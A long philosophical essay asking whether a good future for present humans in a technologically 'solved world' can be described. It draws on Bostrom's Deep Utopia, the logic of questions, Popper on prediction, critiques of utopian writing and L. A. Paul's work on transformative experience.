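# Can We Say What a Good Future for Present Humans Would Look Like?

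## The question and the world it is about

Most utopian writing starts from familiar troubles, such as hunger, overwork and unjust rulers, and imagines a society that has overcome them. A harder question is what people would still want once all such troubles were gone. What would a good future look like for present humans, meaning people alive now, with roughly their current abilities and values, if technology could do nearly anything they asked? The question belongs to ethics, particularly the theory of what makes a life go well. It also depends on psychology, since anyone who answers it has to guess how people would respond to conditions that nobody has lived in.

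The Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024, addresses the question at length in *Deep Utopia* (2024). His earlier *Superintelligence* (2014) dealt with what might happen if people build machines far more intelligent than themselves and the project goes wrong. *Deep Utopia* supposes that it goes right, and asks what people would then do all day and what would give their lives meaning. The book is oddly structured, with an older, fictional Bostrom lecturing for a week while three friends listen and heckle. The lectures come with handouts and with animal fables as assigned reading.

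The economist Robin Hanson gives the most exact description of whose future Bostrom is asking about. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that Bostrom asks how "creatures very much like him" might want to live for eons with peace, vast wealth and full control of machines that do everything better than they do. Hanson means this wording partly as a criticism. Bostrom himself tends to say "we". In an interview with Kirkus Reviews, he asked what would be a good future for humanity, "collectively or individually", which leaves open whether he means the species or individual people.

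### The solved world

Medieval Europeans told stories of Cockaigne, a land of plenty where, according to The Independent, the walls were made of sausages and the sky rained cheese. Someone with a full refrigerator and a delivery app already has something close to that. Bostrom imagines a world several steps further on, and it is easy to picture one less changed than he means.

Plenty need not bring an end to paid work. About a century ago John Maynard Keynes predicted that growing wealth would leave people with little need to work. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom estimated that working time had fallen by perhaps a quarter, and said that people took most of the gain as extra consumption, much of it in goods meant to outdo the neighbours. But if machines did every job better and more cheaply than people, those who wanted more money could no longer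 get it by working. Bostrom thinks that a society could cope with this by teaching people to use leisure well. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), in his review of *Deep Utopia*, reports that the book classes the loss of jobs as "shallow redundancy" and treats it as the lesser problem.

"Deep redundancy" covers everything else that people do for the sake of a result. Nobody would need to exercise or study, because tiny machines could condition the body during sleep and a machine could edit new knowledge directly into the brain. Others might even care for children better than their parents could. Bostrom calls this the post-instrumental condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort, at home or at work. A solved world is a future in this condition, where technology and good government have removed all practical problems.

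Even a solved world does not satisfy every wish. Two billionaires who each want the largest yacht on Earth cannot both have it, however rich everyone becomes. People might also continue to provide a few services because customers want a human to provide them. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom gives Johnathan Bi the examples of priests, prostitutes and politicians.

Bostrom also supposes, separately, that the world is "plastic". At technological maturity, when a civilization can do nearly everything that is physically possible, human nature itself becomes malleable, and people could alter their bodies, moods, talents and tastes at will. This undermines the original question more than the robots do. If human nature is fixed, we can take people's wants as given and ask which arrangements would meet them. In a plastic world, people could also change themselves, so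 a bored person could either find something interesting to do or have the boredom removed.

Bostrom expects superintelligent machines to bring all this about, though he told Clearer Thinking that other technology could in principle achieve most of it. He sets aside all the problems that could arise on the way, including whether the machines would do what their makers intend, whether people would use them to oppress one another, and how people should treat machines that may have minds. He grants that most effort should go into those problems, but thinks somebody should still ask what would come after they are solved.

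### Why ask now

Hammerton picks out two reasons from the opening pages of the book, one of them practical. Bostrom writes that civilization seems to be nearing a "critical juncture", at which people will make consequential choices about the kind of future they want, and he would like them to think about it first. He said in the Clearer Thinking interview that, if things go well, some group in a laboratory, a government or a worldwide process of deliberation will have to decide, and that he would hate it to rely on a ready-made opinion or a passing mood. He wrote the book partly for that group to read beforehand.

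Bostrom's other reason would hold even if no such choice ever came. He compares the solved world to a particle accelerator, in which physicists create extreme conditions to find out what matter is made of. In ordinary life, the things people care about are bundled together. A teacher likes her subject, needs the salary, enjoys the company and believes the children would be worse off without her, and she has never had to find out how much each matters to her. The solved world removes the salary and the children's need, so she has to ask what she would still get up for, and her answer tells her something about what she values now.

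Hammerton calls both points excellent but complains that Bostrom never returns to them, and that many readers will finish the book unsure why deep redundancy deserved several hundred pages. This seems a fair criticism of the book but a weak objection to the question itself. The comparison with the accelerator does carry a risk, however, because an experiment of this kind works only if the person doing it can tell what she would care about in conditions so different from her own.

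### Four questions in one sentence

If we ask what a violinist who practises for four hours a day would want in a solved world, we could mean at least four things. We could be asking for a forecast of whether the people who actually live in that world will care about violins. We could be asking whether she herself, if she woke up there and could have the skill installed overnight, would take the offer and never miss the practice. We could be asking what would be good for her, since she might take the offer gladly and be worse off for it. Or we could be asking what would be best from an impartial point of view, in which she counts as one among a very large number of beings, some of them perhaps not human.

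A forecast requires evidence about how tastes and institutions change, and it can be accurate whether or not anyone would approve of the outcome. This is the version of the question that interests Hanson, who says he would rather know what far more capable creatures will do than what a creature like himself would do in their place. If a forecaster correctly predicts that the violinist's descendants will despise music, she still doesn't know from the prediction whether to welcome that change.

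What a person would want if she were living in a given future can differ from what she wants now. Bostrom's example is pleasure. Many people say that a life of engineered bliss would disgust them, but he suspects that they might easily change their minds once they had tried it. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that their later opinion is better informed, because a strong enough pleasure might change the person who is judging as well as inform her. "People would love it once they tried it" is a claim about what people would want under changed conditions, and it takes a further argument to show that it would be good for them.

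In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) shows that the difference between what is good for people and what is good impartially matters a great deal in practice. He contrasts a person-affecting perspective, which counts the interests of people who already exist, with an impersonal one, which also counts everyone who might come to exist. His simplest model uses the person-affecting perspective. Suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to raise this to 1,400 years, the average if everyone's yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Suppose also that launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Expected remaining life after a launch is then (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%.

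Hardly anyone would accept such odds on behalf of all future generations. In the same paper, Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed even very long delays to technology can in theory be best, on the impersonal view, if they make extinction less likely. The paper's model is crude, and he goes on to add safety research, impatience and quality of life to it. But much of the difference between the two verdicts comes from the values used to judge a future, and very little from disagreement about machines.

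It is easy to confuse whether a way of being is worthwhile with whether it would be good for an existing person to change to it. A dolphin may have an excellent life, but turning a violinist into a dolphin would not necessarily do her a favour. Bostrom's 2008 essay *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* rightly argues separately that some ways of being open only to greatly enhanced people would be extremely worthwhile, and that it could be good for human beings to become such people.

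The impartial version also raises the question of who counts. *A Solved World*, a review in Arena Magazine, finds it odd that Bostrom never explores how anything other than humans would fare, since humans in such a world would change and would want to. This is a serious omission if the question is what future would be best overall, but a defensible way to limit the subject if the question is what would be good for present humans.

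### What it is to value something, and to be well off

People value some things as a means to something else and some things for themselves. They brush their teeth to avoid toothache, and would happily stop if they could never get one. They listen to music mostly because they like it. Philosophers call the first kind of value instrumental and the second final or intrinsic. Bostrom's term "post-instrumental" describes a world in which human effort has lost its instrumental value.

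Offering people a shortcut often shows whether they value something only for its results or also for itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* observes that climbers on Everest turn down a helicopter ride, so being at the top cannot be all they want. In his conversation with Bi, Bostrom applies the same test to parents. He imagines a robot that does everything for a child better than its mother does, and looks so much like her that nobody notices the swap. He says something would still be lost if the relationship between this particular mother and child was valuable in itself.

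The test gets harder to apply where people value usefulness itself. A nurse may care, for its own sake, about being needed by others, but in the solved world her patients would be in perfect health and wouldn't need her. Ending practical problems could therefore remove things people value as well as chores. Bostrom aptly likens practical necessity to an insect's outer skeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape, because things valued for themselves can depend on things that nobody would choose.

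Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being, or what makes a life good for the person who lives it, into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists say that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists say that it consists in getting what one wants, whether or not one enjoys it. Objective-list theorists say that certain things, typically including knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person even if she neither wants nor enjoys them.

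Theories of wellbeing give different accounts of the solved world. For a hedonist it is close to ideal, since the technology could supply enormous pleasure and abolish pain. It is harder for a desire theorist to assess. Most ordinary desires would be fulfilled, but desires to own the largest yacht or to be indispensable would not. Technology could also change people's desires, so one could make a life go better by deleting the desires that are hard to fulfil, which looks like a trick. Many desire theorists therefore count only idealized values, meaning what someone would value with more knowledge, clearer thought and more time to reflect. On a list theory, the answer depends on which goods are on the list. Friendship could flourish, but achievement would be hard to attain if it requires that one's efforts make a difference. Hammerton describes a similar problem for meaning. According to the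 philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating the good might be enough.

One story in the book shows how much depends on the choice of theory. A rich man leaves his fortune to a foundation for the benefit of his space heater. The trustees don't know how to benefit a thing without preferences, so they fit it with an AI and gradually raise it to superintelligence. In Astral Codex Ten's retelling, the story ends with the question of what the trustees should have done if the heater had asked, early on, to go back to being a heater. Before the upgrade the heater has no pleasures or desires, so hedonists and desire theorists can find nothing that would be good for it as it is, and afterwards it has only the desires that the trustees gave it.

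### A survey without a verdict

Bostrom does not choose among these theories or say which life in a solved world would be best. Several reviewers criticize him for this. A reviewer whom Hanson quotes complains that the fictional lecturer runs out of time on page 427 without answering the main question, and that the book is a survey of all possible answers. Astral Codex Ten describes a series of proposals, each meant for readers with stricter demands about what counts as a life that isn't cheating, and regrets that none of the book's several stories takes place in the utopia it is about. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) points out, for example, that Bostrom raises the worry that population growth might use up the wealth, but says too little for anyone to guess whether there is a good answer.

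He has never claimed otherwise. He told Clearer Thinking that the book does not argue for a thesis, and that he meant it to put readers in a position to think for themselves. That is a reasonable aim, but it does not help a reader who has to decide.

The complaints also differ in kind. The reviewer Hanson quotes wanted specific predictions, which Bostrom was not offering. Hammerton's objection is stronger because it concerns a question that Bostrom does take up. Bostrom suggests that the immense pleasure and beauty of life in a solved world might make up for a shortage of meaning. Whether they would depends on how much pleasure and meaning each contribute to the value of a whole life, and Bostrom gives no way to weigh them against each other.

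## Working out why the question seems to have no answer

People who ask what creatures like us would want in a million years often conclude that nobody can say. They may be right, but questions go unanswered for different reasons. If there is no Sunday ferry, nobody can say when it leaves, and the question should be dropped. Someone who asks how long a journey will take without saying where it starts only needs to add the starting point. Before we abandon the million-year question, we should find out which of these it resembles.

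### Answers and presuppositions

The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin was one of the first to treat questions as logical objects in their own right. In *Questions* (1958), he proposed a postulate that many later logicians adopted. *Hamblins zweites Fragen-Postulat aus inferentialistischer Sicht* (2014) words it as "knowing what counts as an answer is equivalent to knowing the question." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives the example "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" Someone understands this question if she knows that she has three statements to choose from, one for each country, even if she has no idea where Jones lives.

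In 1976, the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel called such statements direct answers. A direct answer gives what the asker requested, no more and no less, and it can be false. For example, "Jones lives in Spain" is a direct answer even if he lives in Germany. "Jones lives somewhere warm" is too vague to be one, even if it is true.

Questions also have presuppositions. Belnap, in *Questions* (1969), defined a presupposition as a statement that must be true if the question is to have any true answer. The question about Jones presupposes that he lives in one of the three countries. If he lives in Portugal, every direct answer is false, and the helpful response is to deny the presupposition, which logicians call a corrective answer. Wiśniewski, in *Semantics of Questions* (2015), calls a question sound if at least one of its direct answers is true. "Who wrote *Principia Mathematica*?" is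 sound, but "Who is the only author of *Principia Mathematica*?" is not, because two people wrote it.

A reply can be useful without being a direct answer. Wiśniewski calls "Jones lives in Italy or Spain" a partial answer, because it narrows the possibilities without settling on one. "Jones does not live in Germany" is an eliminative answer, because it rules one out. These are probably the best answers anyone can hope for about the very distant future, and a person who counts only direct answers will overlook how much she has learned from them.

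Logicians disagree about what counts as a possible answer to a question. If someone asks who is coming to dinner, "Paul is coming" is a possible answer under some theories, while under others only the whole guest list is. The 2014 paper on Hamblin's postulate concludes that understanding a question is a matter of degree, which seems right for the question about a million years from now. Most of us can suggest a few possible answers, such as company or something interesting to do, and can recognise that "blue" is not one, but we could not say what a complete answer would look like. So the question has some meaning, but we lack a clear understanding of it as well as an answer.

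### Five ways for a question to fail

The passenger waiting for the Sunday ferry has asked a question with a false presupposition. To find presuppositions, we can write down several possible answers and look for what they all imply. "At six", "at nine" and "at midnight" all imply that a ferry runs. Similarly, "they would want friendship" and "they would want to be left alone" both imply that there will be creatures like us, which is far from certain. Our species is only about 300,000 years old, and people who can redesign their own minds may leave no descendants who resemble us. The answers also suggest that these creatures will all want much the same things, but even members of the same family want different things.

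Wiśniewski points out that "Who likes Mary?" arises only if the answer to "Does anybody like Mary?" is yes. We can treat the million-year question the same way and first ask whether there will be creatures like us. Or we can make it conditional and ask what such creatures would want if they existed. The conditional version presupposes only that they could exist, and anyone who cares whether such a life would be good loses very little by switching to it.

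"How long does it take to get to the airport?" has a different defect, a missing specification. We can test for this by imagining a helper who knows every relevant fact, including the timetables and the traffic, and asking whether she would still need to know what we meant. She would, because we haven't told her where we are starting from or whether we have a car. A helper who knew everything about the far future would have just as many questions about what we meant by creatures like us. She would have to ask whether they are like us in their bodies, their abilities or their values. If they share our values, we already know a good deal about what they want, and if they don't, it is unclear why they count as like us. She would also have to ask whether they have lived through a million years of change or fell asleep today and woke up then.

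We also have to specify how complete an answer we want. Wiśniewski notes that "Who likes Mary?" can be a request for everyone who likes her or for at least one person who does. Nobody could list everything people want even today, so a complete list for creatures living a million years from now would be impossible regardless of the time gap. We have a better chance of naming one thing they would want.

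Some questions are clear and have a true answer, but the evidence is out of reach. For example, there is an exact number of people who lived in London on the first day of 1300, once we have decided whether to count the suburbs, but nobody took a census. We can recognise this failure by describing an observation that would settle the question and saying what prevents us from making it. If the million-year question is a request for a forecast, it fails in this way, because somebody alive at the time could ask people what they want and we cannot.

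The question about London lacks both a specification and evidence, and we can supply only the specification. We can draw the boundary at the walls or further out, as long as we say which. Without a census, the most we can do is ask something easier, such as whether the number was closer to 50,000 or to 500,000, which surviving tax records might help to settle. People who discuss the far future often confuse the two problems. "Let's assume that they will still love music" is a guess about a matter of fact, though it sounds like a way of making the question more precise. Other people wait for evidence about what "like us" means, when they could simply decide.

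Some questions have no answer because no fact would settle them. Imagine asking a couple with one son what they would have called a daughter. If they had picked a name before he was born, there is a true answer. If they never discussed it, and would have chosen on a whim in the hospital, there may be nothing that makes "Clara" right and "Ruth" wrong. To test whether a question is of this kind, we can imagine knowing every fact, including those nobody could observe, and clearing up every ambiguity. If we could then settle the question only by writing the answer into it, it has no answer.

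The million-year question may fail in this way if it asks what a particular person would want after living through all that change. Imagine a violinist who can alter her tastes. If she first makes herself more patient, she may come to love very long pieces of music and choose later changes to suit that love. If she first makes herself more sociable, she may give up the violin for choirs. There may be nothing about her today that determines which change she makes first. Idealized values may be indeterminate for a similar reason. There can still be facts about the range of outcomes. For example, if no series of changes open to her would lead her to want constant pain, we can rule that out without being able to say what she would want instead.

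A question can also have many proposed answers and no way to check them. Suppose someone dreams about an empty house and asks what it means. One friend says that she fears loneliness, another that she longs for a fresh start, and nothing she does afterwards would make either friend withdraw their answer. We can test for this problem by asking people who propose an answer what would make them withdraw it. People who say that creatures like us would want ever deeper love, or ever harder games, usually can't name anything that would. Imagining that the creatures are delighted doesn't help much, since they may have altered themselves to be delighted with whatever they have. The problem can sometimes be fixed. If two people first agree on a set of values for judging futures, they can at least find out whether a proposed answer does well by those values.

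It is best to check first whether the million-year question is underspecified, because it fails differently depending on what we mean by it. If we are asking for a forecast, we lack evidence. If we are asking what the violinist would want after a million years of altering herself, there may be no fact that makes an answer true. If we are asking what would be good for her, we can't check an answer until we have said what we think makes a life go well. People who call the whole question unanswerable have usually noticed one of these problems and assumed that it affects every version.

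### Two arguments that the inquiry is impossible

A critic could reply that this sorting is a waste of time because nothing sensible can be said about the values of the distant future, however the question is read. The philosopher John Danaher considers two arguments for this view in *Axiological Futurism*. Axiology is the theory of what is good and bad, and axiological futurism is his name for the systematic study of how human values could change. He distinguishes a descriptive version, about how values are likely to change, from a normative one, about how they should change.

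One objection is that any attempt to predict values is hopelessly speculative and will probably turn out wrong. Danaher grants that futurists have a poor record, but replies that this counts equally against every study of the future. More importantly, he wants to map the values that people could come to have, so that others can plan for several possibilities, rather than make precise predictions. On his map, people can add to or remove from their list of goods and bads, as many did when they stopped thinking of premarital sex as bad. They can also widen or narrow the circle of beings that count, or rank goods or beings differently. He says the end of slavery could be either a widening of the circle or a change in ranking.

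This is a good reply to a critic who thinks the only purpose of studying the future is to forecast it, but it still relies on some prediction. Danaher admits that the space of possible values is larger than anyone can imagine, and he sets aside cases he considers implausible, such as a society that values only the pleasure of scratching one's knees. That judgment is itself a rough forecast. He also fills in the map mostly with goods that philosophers already discuss, such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship and beauty, so it is likely to be least complete for the strangest futures.

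*Predicting what future people value*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the critic's case more sharply: either our descendants will have values like ours or they will have values we cannot predict, so research on the subject is pointless. The post rejects this, arguing that values have changed throughout history and that researchers have already made progress in predicting how they might change again. When a reader asked what progress, the author cited work by Hanson and Bostrom on how competition, such as a race to colonize space, might favour ruthless values over compassionate ones. The author conceded that nobody could call these successful predictions, and later expressed more sympathy for a version of the critic's view.

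That concession seems right for forecasting, but the dilemma matters little for evaluating futures. We can ask whether a ruthless civilization would be bad without knowing how likely it is, just as a couple can agree, before seeing any houses, that they would hate to live beside a motorway.

The other argument Danaher considers is that we cannot think outside our own moral outlook. It shapes what we notice and what strikes us as good, so when we try to imagine different values, we only produce variations on our own. Critics can point to imaginative resistance, the difficulty people have with stories that require them to endorse a moral attitude they reject. Danaher replies that scholars dispute its nature, and that the moral variety of human history and art suggests that imagining other values is hard but not impossible. Historians and anthropologists regularly become "tourists" in other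 people's worldviews. Following Thomas Kuhn, he observes that a historian of science can work out what it was like to believe in phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released, without believing in it herself. He adds that we can push our present values to their logical extremes, for instance by imagining that we cared equally about all sentient life. In a footnote, he suggests that the argument may prove too much, since it would also rule out any moral philosophy that tries to get beyond current opinion, which philosophers do all the time.

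These replies are not equally strong. The comparison with historians shows that a person can understand values she does not hold, but a historian of phlogiston can read what its defenders wrote, and we have no writing from people a million years from now. Taking our values to extremes will only lead us to more extreme versions of values we already hold. As for the footnote, philosophers clearly try to get beyond the opinions of their time, but the critic doubts that they succeed.

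Danaher concedes that the problem is worse for the normative version, since we may be able to describe an alien set of values without feeling any attachment to it. This would be a serious difficulty if we had to say what values people ought to have by a standard independent of our own. But if we are asking whether a future would be good by the values of people alive now, our own outlook is the one we need, and our inability to adopt another is no objection. Separately, we could still be badly wrong about what a strange life would be like for the person living it.

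### Popper on the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could prove that nobody can predict the course of history. He was arguing against what he called historicism, the belief that social scientists can discover laws of historical development and use them to predict what comes next. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, by the blogger naimisha_forest, quotes the argument from the 1957 preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*. Its premises are that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. Popper infers that we cannot predict the future course of history, that there can therefore be no scientific theory of historical development on which to base such predictions, and that historicism therefore fails.

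Nearly all of the argument depends on the premise that we cannot predict the growth of knowledge. Popper defends it informally by saying that we cannot anticipate today "what we shall know only tomorrow." As naimisha_forest explains, anyone who had a clear idea in 1957 of how the internet would work would already have had that knowledge, so it could not have been a future discovery. Popper did not regard this reasoning as a logical proof. He said he had a separate proof, which he published in 1982, that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

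The informal argument doesn't rule out vague forecasts. Someone in 1957 could have guessed, without knowing how to build a network, that computers would one day exchange messages. The argument is much stronger against detailed forecasts over long periods, and a million years allows time for many discoveries. Danaher accepts that Popper's arguments apply to his own project. He agrees that researchers may be able to eliminate some futures but can never narrow them down to one, which in Wiśniewski's terms means they can give eliminative answers to a question about the future but no direct answer.

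Popper said that his argument applies only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences events, and he allowed that social scientists can predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. The work on competition and ruthless values is a conditional prediction of this kind. It concerns what would happen if groups raced one another to settle space, and it can be sound even if no such race takes place.

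Evaluating a future is also a conditional judgment. We can say that a world without disease would be better than ours in that respect without committing to a date by which doctors will have cured everything. Bostrom does the same with his solved world, supposing the technology exists without predicting when anyone will invent it.

Popper's argument still limits what an evaluation can achieve. We can judge only the futures we can describe, and some of the best ones may depend on ideas nobody has had yet. Someone living before the novel existed could have compared many possible futures without considering one in which people spent their evenings reading novels. So we may be able to say that one described future is better than another, but we should be much more hesitant to say that any of them is the best possible.

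### When it is fair to change the question

If nobody can answer a question as it stands, the natural response is to answer a related one. Mathematicians do this deliberately. In *How to Solve It* (1945), George Pólya advised students who are stuck on a problem to solve an easier related problem first. One of his examples is to find the diagonal of a box with length *a*, width *b* and height *c*. A student who can't see how to do this may know how to find the diagonal of a flat rectangle. For the floor of the box, it is *d* = √(*a*² + *b*²). She can then return to the original problem and use *d*. The lengths *d* and *c* are the short sides of a right-angled triangle whose long side is the diagonal of the box, so the answer is √(*d*² + *c*²), or √(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²).

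People also change the question without noticing. In *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick called this attribute substitution. Someone who has to judge one thing, such as how likely an event is, instead judges a related thing that comes to mind more easily, such as how well the event fits a stereotype. One of their illustrations is a survey in which Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz asked college students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers were almost uncorrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. Apparently the dating question brought to mind how the students felt about their love lives, and they used that feeling to answer the question about their lives as a whole, though they surely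 knew the two questions were different.

The same thing can easily happen with descriptions of the far future. A person asked whether creatures like us would be happy in a city of glass towers may instead report whether she likes glass towers. Kahneman and Frederick would expect a swap here because the original question is difficult and a feeling of liking or distaste comes immediately. She will believe her answer is about the future and won't think to ask how her taste in buildings bears on the question.

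Reframing a question means replacing it with a related one that we can work on. This is legitimate when it is more like what Pólya recommended than what the students did. Ideally, every answer to the new question would give us an answer to the old one. Wiśniewski reports that Hamblin said the new question then "contains" the old one. "Which town does Jones live in?" contains "Which country does Jones live in?", since anyone who learns the town can work out the country. It is hard to think of a workable question that contains the one about a million years from now, so we need weaker requirements. Three checks seem enough to catch most bad replacements.

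We should check that we have evidence bearing on the new question. An answer to "What would a perfectly wise being advise us to want?" would tell us a great deal, but we have no such being to consult and would end up attributing our own opinions to it. We do have evidence that helps answer "Which of the things that people now value for their own sake would be impossible in a solved world?" The shortcuts people refuse, such as taking a helicopter up Everest, are evidence of what they value for its own sake, and we can then consider whether each of those things could exist without a practical problem.

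We should also check that an answer to the new question would rule out some answers to the old one or change a decision. We can do this before starting any research by listing the possible answers and writing beside each one what we would cross out or do differently. There is plenty of evidence on "What do characters in science fiction usually want?", but no answer to it would rule out anything about what real creatures would want. The question about what a solved world makes impossible is more useful. If one answer is that nobody would need a nurse, we can cross out every description of that world in which nurses have everything they now care about. A group with the power to shape such a world might also decide to leave some of the nursing to people.

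Finally, we should state what we left out. Asking which present goods would be impossible in a solved world leaves out any new goods that people might discover there, and how much each loss would matter. These omissions don't make the question a bad one, but a reader who doesn't know about them could mistake a list of losses for a verdict on the whole future. The student who used the floor of the box knew she had left out the height and put it back at the end. With the far future, we often can't put back what we left out, so we have to report it alongside the answer.

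A replacement question can pass these checks for one purpose and fail them for another. Hanson prefers to ask what far more capable creatures will do. Economics and evolution provide some evidence about this, and an answer could affect the plans of someone who wants to prepare for such creatures or slow their arrival. But his question leaves out whether what they do would be good, so it cannot replace the original for someone deciding which future to hope for.

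## How well people can judge lives unlike their own

People can't judge life in a solved world from experience, the way a couple who know what traffic sounds like can judge living beside a motorway. They can try to imagine it, predict how they would feel, or listen to others who have been through something similar. Philosophers and psychologists have found serious faults in each method, but the faults matter more for some questions than for others.

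### Pictures of happiness

George Orwell thought that no writer had managed to describe lasting happiness. In a 1943 essay for the weekly *Tribune*, signed John Freeman, he praises Dickens's portrayal of the poor Cratchit family enjoying themselves in *A Christmas Carol*. He argues that readers believe in the family's happiness because Christmas comes once a year and the Cratchits have enough to eat for once. H. G. Wells's utopias have no poverty, dirt or war. Orwell agrees that we all want to be rid of those things, but doubts that anyone wants to live in the hygienic garden suburb that is left. He finds the same failing in preachers, who can terrify a congregation with a detailed hell but fall back on words like "bliss" to describe heaven.

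Orwell suspects that people can imagine happiness only as relief from something. Overworked peasants pictured heaven as endless rest, and medieval spring songs were cheerful because spring brought fresh meat and milk after months of salt pork. He compares the inventors of utopias to a man with a toothache who thinks happiness means not having a toothache.

Orwell's evidence comes from books, however, and a life can be enjoyable to live but dull to read about, as most people's happiest years would be. His toothache comparison is also weaker than it seems, because the man is wrong to think happiness consists in not having a toothache but right that he would be better off without it. Orwell seems to accept this, because he goes on to say that making war and hunger impossible is a good objective, even if nobody can describe the resulting world in detail.

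Holden Karnofsky argues in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that utopias seem unappealing in large part because of the limits of description. His example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest on art, chess and tennis. Nearly every sentence in a summary of the book sounds to him like an improvement on present life, yet when he pictures the place he sees fake smiles and people playing tennis half-heartedly. He thinks utopias tend to sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because a writer can show only a few ways of living, and alien because readers miss things about their own lives that they could not easily name. When he asked several hundred people to rate short descriptions of utopias, none averaged as high as 4 out of 5.

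A writer can avoid these problems by saying only that everyone is free to live as they like. Such an abstract description offends fewer people, but it gives them little to picture. Karnofsky also says that a description of today's world would probably have horrified most people a thousand years ago, though he thinks our world is much better overall than theirs.

A reader's distaste for a described future is weak evidence against it, but we shouldn't ignore it. It helps to ask whether she would still object after reading a longer and more varied description. If she dislikes *Walden Two* because she hates tennis, she would have no complaint once she learned that the residents could do something else. But more detail wouldn't change her mind about *Brave New World* if she objects to the state raising all the children. That conflicts with something she values, and she can recognize the conflict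 without knowing what living there would feel like.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides visions of utopia into concrete and sublime ones, and his main complaint about the concrete ones is that they are too small. A friend of his hopes to spend the far future sitting on a giant pile of pizza and playing video games. Carlsmith compares such hopes to Bostrom's example of great apes who consider whether to evolve into humans and list having a lot of bananas among the advantages. Humans can have as many bananas as they like, but the apes would have left out nearly everything people care about.

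A sublime utopia avoids this mistake by emphasizing that the best life is beyond our understanding, but it may then give us nothing to want. "Eternal union with God in perfect love" is less parochial than a heaven of hymns and family reunions, but most people would find the reunions easier to look forward to. Carlsmith worries more about thinking too small, and would leave the details to wiser people in the future.

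The apes in Bostrom's example were right to expect more bananas, but wrong to treat a short list of improvements as a description of the whole future. It is also unclear how much they would have gained by their own standards. Apes have no use for opera, and it takes a further argument to show that goods they cannot conceive of would make the future better for them.

### Values that can only be learned by living

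The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the best-known argument that we can't evaluate some lives in advance. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), a summary of her 2014 book, she imagines Dracula offering to turn you into a vampire. Your friends who have accepted are delighted, but they say you can't understand what being a vampire is like until you become one. You have to choose now, and you can't change your mind afterwards.

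Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it. For example, someone who has never seen colour can't learn from a description what light blue looks like. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what a person cares about most. Becoming a vampire would be transformative in both ways, and Paul thinks having a first child often is too.

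Her argument starts from the standard theory of rational choice. An agent lists the possible outcomes of each act, gives each outcome a value *u* and a probability *p*, and works out

expected utility = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *pₙuₙ*.

She then picks the act with the highest total. The theory works only if she can fill in every *u*. Paul argues that in many personal decisions, much of an outcome's value is its subjective value, meaning what it would be like to live it. We normally estimate this by imagining ourselves in the outcome, which requires having had an experience of the same kind. Someone facing an epistemically transformative experience has had no such experience, so she can't fill in that *u* or calculate which act is best. If the experience is also personally transformative, it is unclear whether she should use her current values or the ones she would acquire.

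Paul's conclusion applies only to choices that depend on what the outcome would be like. In *What you Can't Expect when you're Expecting*, Paul and Healy (2013) allow that someone can rationally choose to stay childless if her only reason is that she thinks there are too many people on Earth. Similarly, a person can object to a future in which a few families own everyone else, even if she doesn't know how it would feel to live there.

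Paul's critics reply that we can treat ignorance of our own values like any other kind of uncertainty. Imagine a woman who can have a permanent new sense that lets her perceive magnetic fields. She scores her present life at 30. She has no idea what the new sense would be like, but she thinks there is an even chance that she would come to score life with it at 100 or at −20. The expected score is

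0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−20) = 40,

which is higher than 30, so she should accept. She should do so as long as the chance of the good result is above about 42%. If she followed a rule of avoiding the worst possible result, she would refuse however good the odds were, because −20 is less than 30. Paul and Healy point out that a rule like this could tell everyone to stay childless, including those who believe they would love having a baby.

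Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, gives a formal version of the averaging reply. He notes that the woman doesn't have to know what each possible experience is like. She only has to consider which numbers she might assign to it, and she can gather evidence about that. If 70% of a large random sample of people like her put a high value on being a parent and 30% a low one, she can start with a 70% chance that she will value it highly.

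Paul objects that a decision made this way isn't authentic. She wants people to choose from their own point of view, understanding what they are choosing, and she thinks a survey can't give them that understanding. *Reply to Symposiasts* (Paul, 2019) compares the person who relies on a survey to a blind man who learns that green would be his favourite colour but still doesn't know what green looks like. Pettigrew answers that the woman is using other people's reports to find out about herself, not simply following the majority, and that she would ignore the reports if she learned that the respondents disagreed with her about everything else.

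Pettigrew's argument is stronger if we are evaluating a future rather than choosing a life. To decide whether a future would be good for us, we need a rough idea of how good it would be, which we may be able to get without knowing how it would feel. Paul's other objection is harder to answer. She says that people who have had a frontal lobotomy seem happy and content afterwards, but that this is no reason to have one. The woman's score of 100 could mean that the new sense would give her a great deal of what she now cares about, or that it would turn her into someone who is pleased with it, and the calculation gives the same result in both cases.

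The numbers are also hard to obtain. Parents can fill in a survey, but nobody has perceived magnetic fields as the woman would, or lived in a solved world, so we have little basis for choosing between −20 and −200. Yet replacing −20 with −200 lowers the expected score from 40 to −50, which means she should refuse. The method is useful for stating our ignorance precisely, but it can't reduce it.

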